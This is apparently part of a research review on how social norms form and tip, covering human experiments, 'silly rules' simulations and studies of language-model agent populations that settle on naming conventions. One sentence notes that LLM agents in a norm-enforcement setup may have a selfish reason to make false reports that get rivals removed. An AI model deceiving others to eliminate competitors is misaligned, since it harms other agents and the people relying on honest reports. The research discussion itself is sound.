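
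### Cooperation on fixed networks

In Nowak and May's grid model, cooperators survive because they form clusters, and players on the edge of a cluster copy whichever neighbour scored highest. Later simulations suggested that cooperation would be even more common on networks where a few people have many links. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested both ideas with 1,229 people. They placed 625 on a 25-by-25 grid, where each person had four neighbours, and the other 604 on an uneven network, where each person had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

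In each round, participants chose to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once. From each neighbour, they earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 if they defected against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. Existing simulations predicted high cooperation at these payoffs. Instead, cooperation started at around 60% on both networks, dropped quickly to around 40% and settled near 30%, following almost the same curve on each.

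The participants' choices explain why. They could see their neighbours' earnings, but those earnings did not predict their next move. They responded to what their neighbours had done and to their own last move. Someone who had just cooperated was more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Someone who had just defected was no more likely to cooperate in that case, and if anything was less likely to. This pattern is called "moody conditional cooperation". In the simulations, a cluster of cooperators grows because outsiders see how much its members earn and copy them, so the cluster loses that advantage if nobody copies high earners.

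One model had predicted this. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had found the moody pattern in an earlier experiment on a smaller grid, reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) put that pattern into simulated agents and found that the network made no difference. The paper appeared in January 2012, seven months before the results of the large experiment. The modellers had fitted the decision rule to one group of people and used it to predict how another group would behave on a kind of network the first had never played on.

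Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also ran a control in which participants got new neighbours every round. Cooperation was low from the start, but the same people had already played more than 50 rounds with fixed neighbours, which may have affected how they played. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, avoided this problem by analysing 400 players in separate groups, 15 with fixed positions and ten with changing ones. They also conclude that the way people update their strategies does not promote cooperation on networks.

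The large experiment used only one set of payoffs. A fixed network might still help people cooperate where the benefit to each neighbour is much larger relative to the cost, so the result counts against the earlier predictions only for this game.

### How large a minority can change a convention?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) asked how many determined people it takes to replace an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and never switched.

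In the model behind the experiment, people say whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 encounters. Suppose that a share $C$ of the group is committed to the new name, and that the new name currently makes up a share $p$ of everything people hear. Let $f(p)$ be the probability that a person has heard it more than six times out of 12, with a coin toss deciding ties. The share of people saying the new name is then

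$$p'=C+(1-C)\,f(p).$$

With a committed minority of 20%, use of the new name settles at about 21%. A few people switch after an unusual run of encounters, but too few to persuade the rest. At 25%, $p'$ stays above $p$ until the new name has taken over. The outcome changes when the minority reaches about 24%, close to the 24.2% in the researchers' own simulations of large groups.

The experiment's results matched this prediction well. In all five groups with a minority below 25%, the old name survived, even at 21%. In all five with a minority of 25% or more, most of the other participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

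According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the researchers first estimated the memory length of 12 encounters from earlier experiments on the same website, rather than choosing it freely afterwards, and the new data gave a similar value. This matters because the threshold depends heavily on memory. It is above 10% if people remember four encounters and about 40% if they remember 100. A threshold between 21% and 25% fits only memories of roughly 9 to 13 encounters.

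An earlier model predicted a critical share of 10%, which the experiment contradicted. Agents in that model choose at random among the names they have heard, so a few encounters with a new name can influence them. In the newer model, they choose the most common name, which makes the old convention much harder to displace. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal. In the newer model, a minority of less than 10% is enough if people like the new option twice as much as the old one. The participants had no attachment to either name and answered only to their current partner, so the experiment concerns a convention, not a norm that third parties enforce.

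### When does a bad norm survive?

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) came closer to an enforced norm by adding a penalty for standing out. The 1,020 participants were divided into 54 "societies", most with 20 members. In each period, they met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue. Over time, green became the better choice for a growing number of people, until all of them would have been better off if the whole society had switched. But when two people in a pair chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had chosen the less popular colour.

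Let $b$ be the gain from choosing green, $P$ the largest possible penalty and $q$ the share of people who choose green. If the penalty rises in proportion to the share choosing the other colour, a person choosing green can expect to lose $P(1-q)^2$ and a person choosing blue $Pq^2$. Green is then the better choice when

$$q>\frac12-\frac{b}{2P}.$$

This is the tipping threshold, the point at which people should follow others. Somebody still has to go first, and they lose a lot by doing it. Andreoni and colleagues assume that people go first if they believe their example will speed up the change enough, and that these beliefs vary from person to person.

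Under the researchers' central assumption about beliefs, if the threshold is 30%, about six people in a society of 20 would be the first to abandon the old norm, enough to tip the society immediately. At 35%, only about two would go first, but roughly three more would follow them, and then most of the rest would follow those five. At 43%, practically nobody would start. The model therefore predicts that societies abandon the old norm if the threshold is below about 35% and stay trapped if it is well above.

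The predictions were right in 96% of the societies. In one condition, participants who could set the penalty themselves set it too high, which kept the harmful norm in place. This is a reason to doubt that groups will relax a harmful norm once most members dislike it.

The test was less demanding than the 96% figure suggests. The main conditions had thresholds of 23%, 30% and 43%, so they could not distinguish a true cutoff of 35% from one of 40%. The experimenters also made sure everyone knew how preferences were changing. In a real community, people may not know how many of their neighbours privately want change, and researchers have no instruction sheet that gives the values of $b$ and $P$.

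### Which predictions held?

| Prediction | Made before the data? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and fines together work best (Andrighetto and colleagues) | No, the simulation was built to resemble the result | Fits, except that cooperation falls too fast at the end |
| Footbinding ends quickly once enough families pledge (Mackie) | No | Fits, but the role of the pledges is disputed |
| Pledges will help end genital cutting (Mackie) | Yes | Villages made pledges, but their effect is unclear |
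| Communities cut nearly all girls or nearly none | Yes | Failed in Gezira; varied thresholds can accommodate the data |
| Fixed networks raise cooperation | Yes | Failed at the payoffs tested |
| Networks make no difference, given observed human behaviour (Gracia-Lázaro) | Yes | Held |
| A committed 10% can overturn a convention | Yes | Failed |
| It takes about 25% (Centola and colleagues) | Yes | Held |
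| Societies tip if the threshold is below about 35% (Andreoni and colleagues) | Yes | Held in 96% of societies, counting predictions of no change |

Of the seven predictions made in advance, three held, three failed and one remains undecided. Two of the three successes came from changing how the agents decide, after models with other decision rules had given different answers. In both cases, the modellers used earlier experiments with people to set the new rule or its memory length, then tested it on new participants. Modellers have also amended the model of genital cutting, but they have not yet tested it in this way.

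## What do the "silly rules" simulations assume and find?

Centola's and Andreoni's teams could check their models against people playing the same game. The two simulations behind the claims about silly rules have no such check, so their value depends heavily on their assumptions. In both, silly rules help agents that still have something to learn about enforcement. Once they have learned it, the benefit fades or turns into a loss.

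### Whether to stay in the group

In the 2018 study by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some of the 100 agents in a group are punishers, which punish every violation, and the rest never punish. Agents estimate the share of punishers from the members they meet. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each agent either takes part or leaves the group for good, which earns it 0 points from then on.
2. The program pairs the remaining agents and draws a rule for each pair. The rule is silly with probability $d$, the density of silly rules, and otherwise important.
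3. Punishers lose $c$ points by signalling that they are punishers.
4. The program makes one member of the pair the victim and the other the bystander.
5. An outsider keeps the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point in the first case and loses 1 in the second. Under a silly rule, the victim's score doesn't change.

If a share $p$ of the members are punishers, a victim can expect $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ points from an important interaction. An agent is the victim half the time, so, before signalling, each important interaction is worth $(2p-1)/2$ points to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated two shares, 60% and 40%, which give a gain of 0.1 points and a loss of 0.1 points respectively.

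An agent's belief about $p$, the share of members who punish, consists of two counts, as if it had already met some punishers and some non-punishers. After each meeting, it adds 1 to the matching count. An agent that starts with counts of 30 and 20 is fairly sure that about 60% of members punish. One that starts with 1.2 and 0.8 also estimates 60% but is much less sure. If their first partner doesn't punish, the confident agent lowers its estimate to 30/51, or 59%, and the unsure one to 1.2/3, or 40%. Partners signal before they find out which kind of rule applies, so an agent learns as much about the others from a silly interaction as from an important one.

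Agents also value later payoffs less than earlier ones. If silly interactions simply came between the important ones, they would push the important ones further into the future and make them worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prevent this by raising the discount factor from $\gamma$ to

$$\gamma_d=1-(1-d)(1-\gamma).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=0.9$, the new factor is 0.999. Payoffs then lose 0.1% of their value per interaction instead of 1%. Only one interaction in ten is important, so the total value of the important ones stays the same. In effect, silly rules add interactions without taking up time.

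That favours silly rules. According to the ethnography that the study cites, Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The model also leaves out the effort of following a rule, because only outsiders keep or break rules in the model. Members of a group with many silly rules are therefore worse off only through the signalling.

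### Ten times the information, ten times the signalling

The unsure agent whose first partner didn't punish now thinks that only 40% of members do. In a group without silly rules, its next interaction is certain to be important, so it can expect to lose 0.1 points by staying for it. At a density of 0.9, the next interaction has only a one in ten chance of being important, so the expected loss is 0.01 points. This smaller loss lets the agent watch for longer before it decides.

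Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, more silly rules are always better. Their proof uses an agent that takes part in $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ interactions, where $d$ is the density of silly rules, and then makes a final decision. At a density of 0.99, the agent has 10 interactions, of which an average of 0.1 are important; at 0.9999, it has 100, of which an average of 0.01 are important. As the density approaches 1, the agent learns the share of punishers almost exactly and risks almost nothing. Unlike the simulation results, this result doesn't depend on the details of a program.

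It does depend on signalling being free. When it isn't, a punisher loses $c/(1-d)$ points by signalling for each important interaction, and this bill grows without limit as $d$ approaches 1. A punisher gains from membership only if

$$\frac{c}{1-d}<\frac{2p-1}{2}.$$

Suppose 60% of members punish and each signal takes $c$ = 0.02 points from a punisher. Without silly rules, a punisher gains 0.1 points per important interaction and loses 0.02 by signalling, for a net gain of 0.08. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, it signals ten times per important interaction and loses 0.2, twice what it gains. Punishers lose points by being members at any density above 0.8.

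The paper is inconsistent, however, about when punishers lose $c$. In its list of steps, they lose it before the program assigns the roles, and so in every interaction, as in this calculation. In another passage, a punisher loses it only when it is the bystander. The loss at a density of 0.9 is then 0.1, and the punisher just breaks even. The printed payoff formulas match neither version. They subtract $c$ from a punisher as victim and add $c$ to a punisher as bystander, which cancels out on average, so silly rules would never do any harm. Since the simulations did find harm, one of the signs is probably wrong. The general conclusion is the same under either of the first two versions, but anyone rebuilding the model would have to try both, much as Will and Hegselmann had to guess what Macy and Sato meant.

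### A stable group, a scare and a real decline

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out three hypotheses, one for each situation they simulated, and the results supported all three.

| Situation | Share of punishers | Starting counts | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 30 and 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often, unless signalling is very cheap |
| Unfounded doubt | 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
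| Real decline | 40% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

The simulations of the stable group covered every combination of 20 signalling costs and 20 densities of silly rules, with 1,000 groups run for each. At a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their size to the end. The payoffs suggest that the collapse starts with punishers, who are the first to have a reason to leave because only they bear the signalling cost. Once 20 of the 60 punishers have left, they no longer outnumber the 40 non-punishers, and membership stops being worthwhile for anyone.

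In the second situation, members suddenly become unsure of one another although nothing has changed. With cheap signalling and a density of 0.9, about 75% of groups survived for 250 timesteps, where one timestep is the average time between important interactions. The average population was 50. At lower densities, the surviving groups lost most of their members. The result at a density of 0.9 is the study's best evidence for silly rules, but the standard for survival was low, since a group counted as surviving if two members were left. Even in the groups with the most silly rules, about half of the members left, although the group was worth staying in.

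In the third situation, staying loses points on average. Most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few timesteps, and the other groups took considerably longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call rapid collapse "adaptability" because members are better off outside. This holds in the model, where leaving carries no penalty and a non-punisher can never become a punisher. In a real village, people who notice that nobody enforces the fishing limits any more can appoint a warden, and many of them can't easily leave.

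The results also depend on every punisher treating silly and important violations alike. Suppose instead that 60% of members would punish theft but only 30% would punish wearing the wrong feathers. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, a newcomer would find its partners willing to punish in only $0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.3=33\%$ of its interactions. If it applied that estimate to all rules, it would leave a group in which theft is well policed. The more silly rules the group had, the more the newcomer would underestimate how many members would punish theft. Whether silly rules help a real group therefore depends on whether the same people enforce its dress code and its important rules.

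### Practice at punishing

The berry study found a benefit from a silly rule. Koster and colleagues argue that enforcement is a skill, and that a silly rule gives agents more chances to practise it. This benefit doesn't depend on estimating how many others punish.

Each population has 12 agents, and the program picks eight at random for each 1,000-step episode. Once the delayed poison takes effect, an agent earns 1 point per berry instead of 4. An agent that hits another with the punishing beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, meaning it has recently eaten a taboo berry, the punisher also receives 35 points from the environment, for a net gain of 15. The group still loses 20 points, or five healthy berries, each time an agent correctly punishes another.

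The simulations compared three conditions. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, only the poisonous berry was taboo. The third added a silly rule that made one harmless berry taboo as well. The first condition had five populations, and the other two had 15 each.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only after that ate fewer taboo berries. This order makes sense because an agent has little reason to avoid a taboo berry while the others are still bad at aiming.

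At first, the silly rule led agents to eat more taboo berries and punish each other more. But they then learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly than agents with a single taboo. Later in training, they even ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many kinds were taboo.

Koster and colleagues also tested agents individually, taking copies from 20 points in training and putting each one in a room with only a berry or a marked agent. Agents that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. This is good evidence that the individual agents had learned something different, since nobody else in the room could have influenced them.

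A group that avoids poison may not score higher overall, because it also loses points through punishment and through passing up a harmless berry. Koster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the group's total points with and without the silly rule. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. After correction for the ten comparisons, the difference remained significant only in the fourth and fifth. So the silly rule clearly benefited the group for about a fifth of training, and there was no significant difference at the end.

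The evidence that early practice causes the later avoidance of poison is less clear. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. Among those with the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, but with 15 populations the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.75 and 0.15. All the populations with the silly rule punished a lot and were seldom poisoned, though, and a correlation is hard to detect when the cases are so alike.

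*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier draft of the paper. It contains the same test results for group points but numbers the periods third to fifth, and it puts the weaker correlation at −0.5. It says the benefit of learning important rules faster can "easily" outweigh what the silly rule wastes, while the published version omits "easily". But the draft discusses the group's points more frankly, suggesting that the advantage may have been temporary because of the burden of maintaining a useless norm, or because agents avoided poison clumsily, for example by moving more slowly. It calls such burdens "a strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

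### What the designers supplied

In the berry game, the program sets which berries are taboo, detects every violation, marks the offender and rewards any agent that punishes it. The agents have to learn these rules by trial and error, which is difficult, but they don't create any of them.

The reward for punishing matters most. In Axelrod's model, a punisher loses 2 points and gets nothing back, which is why his norm needed metanorms. In the berry game, an agent gains almost as much by punishing a marked agent as by eating four berries, so the second-order problem never arises. The condition without taboos suggests what would happen without this reward. There, the beam always takes 20 points from its user, and agents learned more quickly to stop hitting one another than in either of the other conditions.

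Koster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment will evolve, because they supplied an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for it. The 2021 draft lists as "a clear limitation" that the study doesn't show how the norms themselves emerge. They also conjecture that if the program marked agents that failed to punish a violation, others would learn to punish those agents too. I expect they are right, but only because the program would also reward that punishment.

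A less obvious assumption is that practice at enforcing the silly rule transfers perfectly to the important one. A marked agent looks the same whichever taboo it broke, and the others punish it with the same beam for the same reward. Koster and colleagues defend this by arguing that much of the work of punishing, such as chasing the offender, is the same whatever the offence. That seems reasonable for chasing or shaming people, but less so for fraud or pollution, where most of the work is finding out that somebody broke the rule, and years of mocking people for wearing the wrong feathers would be little help with that.

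Researchers can study how far people transfer enforcement from one norm to another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines the related question of whether people who watch others punish certain violations can learn general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations. The study treats this learning as not yet understood, which is a reason not to assume in a model that enforcement transfers.

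### Do the two models support each other?

Both simulations found that silly rules can help a group, but the mechanisms are different, so the second result does not replicate the first. The agents in the 2018 model already know how to punish and are unsure only about one another. The agents in the berry game have to learn to punish, and in their announcement of the study Koster and colleagues write that their result is "only possible" because the simulation focuses on learning. If the berry agents had already been expert punishers, the silly rule would have given them no useful practice, whereas the 2018 result does not depend on practice.

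So neither study replicates the other. A mistake in the code of the 2018 model, for instance, would not have shown up in the berry game. Each study is, in Macy and Sato's terms, an existence proof that silly rules can help under the conditions it simulates.

Both simulations also share some assumptions: the designers choose the rules, every violation is visible to those who might punish it, and whoever punishes important violations is just as ready to punish silly ones. If real groups differ on the last point, both results are in doubt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield co-wrote both papers, which makes shared assumptions more likely. An unconnected team might have made the silly rule more burdensome to follow, or rewarded punishment less, and nobody knows what it would have found.

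In each study, silly rules help only while agents are learning. In the 2018 model, they help groups whose members have become unsure, but harm stable groups when signalling is burdensome. In the berry game, the group's advantage appears in the middle of training and then disappears. I would expect this wherever a rule is a continuing burden and its only benefit is information or practice. It suggests that silly rules would be most useful in groups with many newcomers and least useful in groups where everyone has known each other for years.

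Neither study establishes why human societies have so many silly rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that societies are likely to develop them "for good functional reasons", but their simulation starts with the rules in place. Koster and colleagues are more cautious, saying that higher group payoffs alone are not grounds for concluding that silly rules evolved for that reason. They discuss two other explanations. Silly rules may be signals of group membership that take little effort, or people may pass them on together with useful customs because they can't tell which customs matter.

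### Experiments since 2022

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have independently rebuilt either silly rules model. Koster and colleagues have made the learning records behind their plots public, so others can check the statistics without training new agents. Their agents were small neural networks, now outdated, that needed hundreds of millions of steps to learn to recognise a rule-breaker and object, which a modern language model can do without practice.

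Later experiments mostly ask how an agent learns a group's arbitrary rules, not whether the group is better off for having them. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), again including Hadfield, studied how a newcomer finds out whose rules a group follows. The newcomer, an agent built on the language model GPT-4, joins a farming community with five crops. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which crop everybody should harvest. The other villagers are scripted to all harvest the same crop and criticise those who don't.

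Some newcomers had an extra component called the normative module. Before a newcomer acted, the module had the language model predict whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. Chieftains whose predicted views didn't match the community's were given less weight in the newcomer's decisions. If each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, for example, an ignored chieftain would have a weight of 1/16 after four mismatches, compared with 1 for the chieftain everybody obeys.

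When nobody obeyed the single chieftain, the newcomer with the module still tended to follow the chieftain's advice if it had only one neighbour, but almost never did with five. The newcomer without the module often went on harvesting the chieftain's crop despite everyone's criticism. When there were several chieftains and the villagers obeyed one, the newcomer with the module harvested the right crop at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the newcomer without the module often failed to settle on that crop.

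Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and they acknowledge that they don't examine what motivates villagers to enforce the rules. They also write that the module leads to higher welfare for the group. The experiment can't show this, because they tell the agents that the community does better when everybody harvests the same crop but don't model any such benefit.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) comes from outside the two silly rules teams. Its agents assume that the others share some set of norms and infer those norms from the others' behaviour. For example, if agents keep passing up apples on a neighbour's land, a norm against taking them becomes more probable.

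In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms out of 68 possible ones. After 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, so it held roughly four real norms and nine imaginary ones. Some of the imaginary norms overlapped with real ones, such as a rule about a river that is 40% polluted instead of 30%. Others came from coincidences. The cleaners rarely let the river get very dirty, so the newcomer seldom saw agents move around when it was, and concluded that moving at such times was forbidden.

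Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then started three agents without any shared norms and let them try out norms they thought might exist. The agents came to agree on a set of norms, many of them silly. This happened without punishment because the designers had given the agents an inner motive to obey whatever norms they believed in. By the definition used here, these are shared beliefs about norms, since no reactions from others sustain them.

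Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this inner motive probably explains why useless norms lasted, and they note that it can also stabilise harmful ones. They did not test whether the silly norms helped anybody. Their result offers another possible explanation for why silly rules are so common. People who are keen to fit in may see rules where there are none, and then follow them. A society could therefore have many silly rules that do not benefit it.

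*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses language models as agents and still supplies the norms from outside, in the agents' instructions. The agents compete for a limited total reward and can report one another for breaking norms. A separate test, assumed to be always right, determines whether an agent has broken a norm. In the simplest version, the program removes every reported agent, and a removed agent earns nothing more. Since one agent's gain is another's loss, removing a rival can increase an agent's own reward, so here too an agent may have a selfish reason to enforce the norms, and also to make false reports. The paper then explores more robust mechanisms.

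In NormGym, the test with a newcomer in a café or shop, Li and colleagues cite both silly rules studies as the model for their 50 arbitrary norms. Each episode has only one hidden norm, so the results can't show whether having more rules makes any of them easier to learn. One condition for the 2018 mechanism is that agents learn from how others enforce rules, but the language models in NormGym mostly failed to do this. Further training helped somewhat overall but barely improved this ability. For such agents, a dense set of silly rules could mean more penalties without much more information.

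NormGym could be adapted to test this. Experimenters would add between zero and nine silly rules to a setting with one important rule, keep the number of steps fixed, and measure how soon the newcomer stops breaking the important rule. If the 2018 idea carries over to language models, the newcomer should learn faster with more silly rules, at least when those rules are easy to follow. In a second version, the background agents would enforce the important rule but ignore most violations of the silly ones. A newcomer that assumed all rules were enforced as weakly as the silly ones should do worse than it would with no silly rules.

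## Do language model agents form norms or repeat their training data?

In NormGym and the debating club, the experimenters choose the norm and the program enforces it. Other researchers have put language model agents together without a norm to see whether they settle on one. The agents often do, and in the best-studied case the details of the outcome can't have come from their training data. It is less clear whether their general tendency to conform comes from that data, or whether the resulting pattern is a norm at all.

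### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the naming game, the kind of game Centola's team ran with people. Each group had 24 agents running the same model. Randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions and told it to maximise its points. The prompt described a two-player game and didn't mention a group.

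With all four models tested, the groups came to use a single letter, and with three of them they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. The groups choosing from the whole alphabet always settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly preferred from the start. But some groups favoured particular letters even though their members showed no such preference when asked without any memory of earlier interactions.

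This is easiest to see with only two letters, Q and M. Agents without memories chose each about equally often, but most groups settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that already agreed on one letter and, like Centola's team, added a minority committed to the other.

| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
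|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone on Q switched to M without any committed agents. The evidence for a bias is weakest for Claude, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

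### How a group acquires a preference

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 agent repeats its letter 99% of the time after one match and switches to its partner's letter 97% of the time after one mismatch.

If agents always followed this rule, no group would ever agree. When an agent using Q meets one using M, each adopts the other's letter, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement must therefore come from what agents remember beyond the last interaction. An agent that has matched on M and then meets one using Q keeps M 16% of the time. If its partner switches to M as usual, M gains a user. Agents using a popular letter have matched more often, so they keep it more often and it becomes more popular.

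These memories also produce the bias. An agent that has matched on Q and then meets a partner that plays M keeps Q only 6% of the time. The difference between M and Q is larger after two mismatches. An agent that played M and then Q without a match returns to M 85% of the time, while one that played Q and then M returns to Q 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, 56% of third choices are M, although the first two choices were almost evenly split.

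### The contamination objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data probably includes descriptions of such games, a problem called contamination. Agents would behave the same way whether they were working out a convention or reproducing what they learned about conventions in training, so we can't tell from their convergence which is happening.

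Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the game and questioned each model ten times to see whether it recognised the game. Most models called it a coordination game and said that players should repeat a choice that had worked. Many, though fewer, also predicted that play would converge on one choice. GPT-4.1 answered that rational players would "lock in" to their first match.

Barrie and Törnberg also argue that agreement is trivial because the simulation code cuts each agent's list of names to the last one that matched. But Llama 3.1 agents occasionally chose the other name after a match, so the model seems to make the choice itself.

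In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that a group could not agree if its pairs locked in, because different pairs would lock in to different letters. They also asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and every model answered one opponent. So the models were not applying a remembered account of how populations converge. Agents reciting such an account should also have kept an established convention, but the agents in the experiments gave way to committed minorities, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter Q on their own.

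Flint Ashery and colleagues also say that the sizes of the committed minorities matched predictions from human experiments. Claude's threshold of 21% is close to the human threshold of 21% to 25%, but thresholds ranged from 0 to 67% across models, which is not a good match.

I think the reply rebuts the idea that the models recite an outcome. No published experiment shows that M should beat Q, and groups were also biased when the names were random six-character strings. But the models may have learned a strategy from their training data, which is to repeat what works and adapt when it fails. Agents using that strategy would also follow a committed minority, and small quirks in how they apply it could add up to a bias. Barrie and Törnberg asked only about the best move after a success, so the "lock in" answer is little evidence of what models have learned to do after a failure.

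As a control in the original study, Flint Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow requests. After a match, this version chose the same random string again only 47% of the time for one string and 69% for the other. So training on the literature wasn't enough to make the model use the strategy, though instruction tuning may enable a model to apply what it learned from that training.

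How much contamination matters depends on what the experiment is for. If a procurement agent coordinates because its training data described coordination, its owner still has to deal with the consequences. Contamination is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants independent evidence about people, because the agents may be repeating the findings of earlier research on people. Flint Ashery and colleagues explicitly do not use their agents as stand-ins for human participants, so this objection weakens their study less than it does many others.

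### Making the remembered answer wrong

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game with unusual symbols would stop models from recognising its structure. They suggest inventing a new game, but it would also have to be useful for studying human behaviour. A simpler approach is to keep a familiar game and change the payoffs so that the familiar answer loses points.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used a modified ultimatum game to test 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the ordinary game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so it would do better to reject any offer below 40. Only one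 model did so almost without exception. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the cutoff people use in the ordinary game.

Qwen3-32B also seemed to rely on its training data in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. It cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected 32% of the time in the last. In the ordinary game, people often defect in the last round because their partner can no longer retaliate, but in this version an agent gained nothing by defecting.

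These results are good evidence that particular small models repeat behaviour they remember. Bin Tareaf also found that models' answers about whether they recognised a game did not predict how they behaved, which casts doubt on the value of asking them.

In the naming game, ten of the 12 models formed conventions. Six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect a convention. In the five of these with full records, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions, so they had agreed without negotiating. When Bin Tareaf showed each agent the names in a different order, the same five models took 75 to 129 interactions and generally still settled on the same name. So the agents shared a preference for a name as well as for a place in the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start, so list order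 can't explain their results.

Bin Tareaf also tested a naming game that rewards mismatches. This did not reverse the finding that conventions form, which Bin Tareaf counts as a sign of robustness. I read the result differently, because a model that had worked out what to do from the rules should stop agreeing when agreement loses it points. If agents still agree on a name, something other than the payoffs is driving them, and habits learned in training are an obvious candidate.

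### Larger groups are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) studies how the outcome depends on the number of agents. The experiments kept the payoffs and the five-interaction memory, and used four models and eleven word pairs, such as "short" and "tall".

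Running thousands of language model agents would have taken too much computing. But with two words and five remembered interactions, an agent can have only

$$1+4+4^2+4^3+4^4+4^5=1{,}365$$

different memories, including an empty one. So for each model and word pair, Flint and colleagues extracted the probability of choosing each word given each memory. Simulated agents then made their choices from this table.

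To check the method, the researchers compared such probabilities with the written answers of Microsoft's Phi-4 for 64 memories. They found significant differences for four memories, about as many as expected by chance. Simulated groups also closely matched groups of running models in the three cases compared. The table is therefore a good substitute in this game, where an agent's prompt contains little else that could affect its choice. But the groups of thousands did not contain running language models, and agents in real use would have much longer and more varied prompts.

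Larger groups favoured one word more strongly. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 when choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B when choosing between "Black" and "White". Large Llama 3.1 groups often failed to agree on two pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

Chance explains much of the effect of group size. If agents begin by choosing between two words at random, the share using one of them typically differs from half by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. In the small group, an imbalance that large may be enough to make everyone settle on one word even if their habits favor the other. In the large group, the initial imbalance is too small to do this, so the group settles on the word its members' habits favor.

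Individual agents' preferences don't reliably predict what a group will choose. With the pair "straight" and "gay", individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". With "her" and "his", groups from two models chose "her" and groups from the other two chose "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences. Testing one agent or one small group could therefore give the wrong answer for a larger group.

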